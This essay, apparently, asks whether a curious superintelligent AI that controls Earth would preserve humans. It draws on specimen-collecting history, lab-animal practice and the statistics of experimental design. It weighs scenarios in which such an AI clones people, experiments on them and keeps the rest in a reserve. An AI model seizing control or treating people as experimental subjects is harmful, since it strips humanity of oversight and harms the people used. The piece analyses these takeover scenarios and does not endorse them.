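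Hunters who wanted meat, oil and feathers did most of the damage to the great auk. Then the bird's rarity made it attractive to museums and private collectors. In June 1844 an expedition looking for specimens found two auks on the Icelandic island of Eldey, killed both, and threw away their broken egg. The two birds' organs are still in a museum in Copenhagen. No one has reliably recorded a living great auk since. Thomas, Carvalho and colleagues (2017), in *An ‛Aukward’ Tale*, describe "the active role that researchers and research institutions played" in pushing the species towards extinction.

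The remains have been quite useful for some purposes. Thomas and colleagues used DNA, which nobody could read in 1844, to show that the male's skin is probably the one in Brussels. But they add that much about how the bird lived is still unknown, although about 80 skins survive and several scholars have devoted their lives to studying it. A museum could have learned far more by leaving the last pair alone and sending someone to observe them.

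The auk collectors were competing with each other, so their case doesn't show that a curious agent will destroy whatever is rare. A museum that spared an auk would probably have seen it in a rival's display case, so each had a reason to get there first. A single AI in control of the Earth would have no rivals, and it would be worse off if it killed its last specimens too soon. Several AIs competing for humans might behave more like the museums.

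Scientists still disagree about killing rare animals to document them. In April 2014 the biologist Ben Minteer and three colleagues argued in *Science* that taking specimens can endanger small populations, and that photographs, sound recordings and harmless samples are often good enough. In May, more than a hundred scientists signed one of the replies. Joyce Havstad (2019), in *Let Me Tell You ‘Bout the Birds and the Bee-Mimicking Flies*, summarises their argument that collecting poses no special risk to vulnerable populations and that there is no real substitute for a specimen. A museum scientist told her that if they met an ivory-billed woodpecker, a bird nobody has collected since 1925, they would kill it, and that this is "not even an ethical issue."

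Havstad also describes a case in which scientists spared an animal. In 1989 a conservationist in Somalia trapped a black and white shrike that nobody could identify. A colleague in Cambridge advised the finders to photograph, record and measure it, take blood if they could, "but do not kill it." They kept it for fourteen months, released it, and announced a new species in 1991. More than a hundred ornithologists protested that there was no body to examine. In 2008 DNA evidence suggested that the bird was only a colour variety of a known species.

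The scientists who spared the shrike accepted worse evidence because they cared about the bird or its species. Most of their critics thought that taking a few specimens does a population no harm, which is usually true. But the critics were willing to kill an individual bird for a better record, and an agent that cared only about knowledge would presumably agree with them whenever it had specimens to spare.

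None of these cases shows what an agent motivated only by curiosity would do, because everyone who studies animals has other motives too. Even a scientist who dissects flies has friends, obeys laws and may feel sympathy for other animals. When polio broke out in 1966 among the chimpanzees Jane Goodall was studying at Gombe in Tanzania, she and her colleagues gave them vaccine hidden in bananas. A purely curious observer would have had some reason to let the epidemic run, since nobody had ever watched one in wild chimpanzees.

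### What life would curiosity secure?

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists several ways a curious AI might treat the humans it kept alive. It might find suffering more interesting than happiness. It might make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer, as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happens. Or it might let everyone flourish until it had learned what flourishing humans do. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats, he writes, but once they found out what happened, they went back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown.

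In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans to farm animals. They write that farmers keep enormous numbers of hens, often in terrible conditions, because nobody has a more efficient way to make eggs. Farmers have also bred chickens with breasts so large that some can't walk, and they decide which bulls and cows may mate. The only pressure to treat the animals better comes from people who care about them. This fits the history of the Alamogordo chimpanzees, since people who cared about them had to sue to establish that the NIH couldn't refuse to retire them.

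Laboratories have their own reason to control breeding, which is that animals who are all alike make experiments easier. A standard rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

subjects needed in each group ≈ 16σ² / δ²

where σ is how much individuals normally vary (the standard deviation) and δ is the size of the effect the experimenter wants to detect. If human lifespans vary by 12 years and a treatment adds two, the experimenter needs 576 people in each group. With clones whose lifespans varied by only six years, 144 would be enough. Breeders make mice nearly identical by mating brothers with sisters for twenty generations, which takes about five years. With humans it would take about five centuries, so an AI in a hurry would clone them.

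The comparison with farms is unfair in one respect. Caging a hen doesn't spoil her eggs for the farmer, but someone who studies a caged human learns mostly about humans in cages. Researchers have had this problem with mice. In 2016 immunologists reported that mice raised in very clean laboratories have immune systems more like a newborn baby's than an adult's, and that housing them with mice from pet shops made their immune systems more like an adult's. An agent that wanted to know what people are normally like would therefore have a reason to give at least some of them normal lives, even if it didn't care about them.

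### The reason not to interfere

The best reply to Alexander is that if the AI wants to see how humanity develops, as Musk supposes, interfering will change what it is trying to observe. KQED describes how biologists hide in blinds or use unobtrusive sensors, because an animal that notices them may behave differently. Goodall also used her bananas to attract chimpanzees to her camp, and critics later argued that this had made the animals more violent. Scientists needed evidence from many other sites to show that chimpanzees also kill each other where nobody feeds them.

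The astronomer John Ball took this idea much further in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973). He suggested that people have never met aliens because the aliens have set the Earth aside as a kind of zoo or wilderness area and avoid being noticed. If he were right, all of human history would have happened inside such a reserve, and most people would consider their lives free enough.

A curious AI would find it harder to stay hidden than Ball's aliens, because humans would have built it. People who knew that a superintelligence was watching might not bother to become scientists, or might start praying to it. It could erase their memories of it, but that would itself be an enormous interference. An observer that never interfered wouldn't help humans either. It wouldn't protect them from disease, as with the vaccine in bananas, and it might watch a nuclear war without trying to stop it, unless it expected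 the war to leave it nothing more to watch.

A more serious difficulty is that experiments reveal causes faster than observation does. In the 1940s doctors noticed that children in orphanages often developed badly. Lack of affection was one explanation, but so were infections, poor food and whatever had brought the children there. The psychologist Harry Harlow later raised newborn monkeys completely alone, some for a whole year. They grew up severely disturbed, although they had plenty to eat. In general,

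average for the isolated − average for the others = effect of isolation + difference that would have existed anyway

Watching more orphans makes the left side more precise, but it doesn't separate the two terms on the right. Choosing at random whom to isolate makes the last term roughly zero. An AI that watched eight billion people would sometimes find cases where people had been isolated at random, but it would have to wait for them, and they would rarely involve newborn babies.

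So a curious AI has a reason to leave people alone and a reason to experiment on them, but it doesn't have to treat everybody the same way. Suppose it wants to know how isolation affects lifespan, which again varies by 12 years. It could isolate some people at random and leave the rest of the eight billion as they are.

| People it isolates | People it leaves alone | Typical error in the result |
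|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Almost 8 billion | 44 days |
| 1 million | Almost 8 billion | 4 days |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 2 hours |

Alexander's plan of dividing humanity in half gives the most precise answer, but the AI would need to measure lifespan to the nearest two hours to test hardly any theory of human nature. It could learn nearly as much from 10,000 people and leave more than 99.999% of the population undisturbed. The reason not to interfere is therefore considerably stronger than Alexander acknowledges.

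But that is only one experiment, and a superintelligence that found humans fascinating might easily think of a million. If it used new people for each, it would run out of people after about 800,000 experiments like this one. It could reuse some people, or use simulations when they were good enough, but some questions would require whole countries, such as what happens to a society without money or without children. As it used people up, those it had never experimented on would become more valuable, so it would probably keep some in reserve.

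Life in the reserve might be tolerable and in many ways ordinary. People could marry, argue and write novels, but the AI would set the boundary and choose whom to take for its next experiment. They would be worst off once it had no more questions about them. When the chimpanzees at Alamogordo reached that point, they had lawyers and a law the lawyers could use. Humans would have to hope that the AI cared about them or never put their land to another use.
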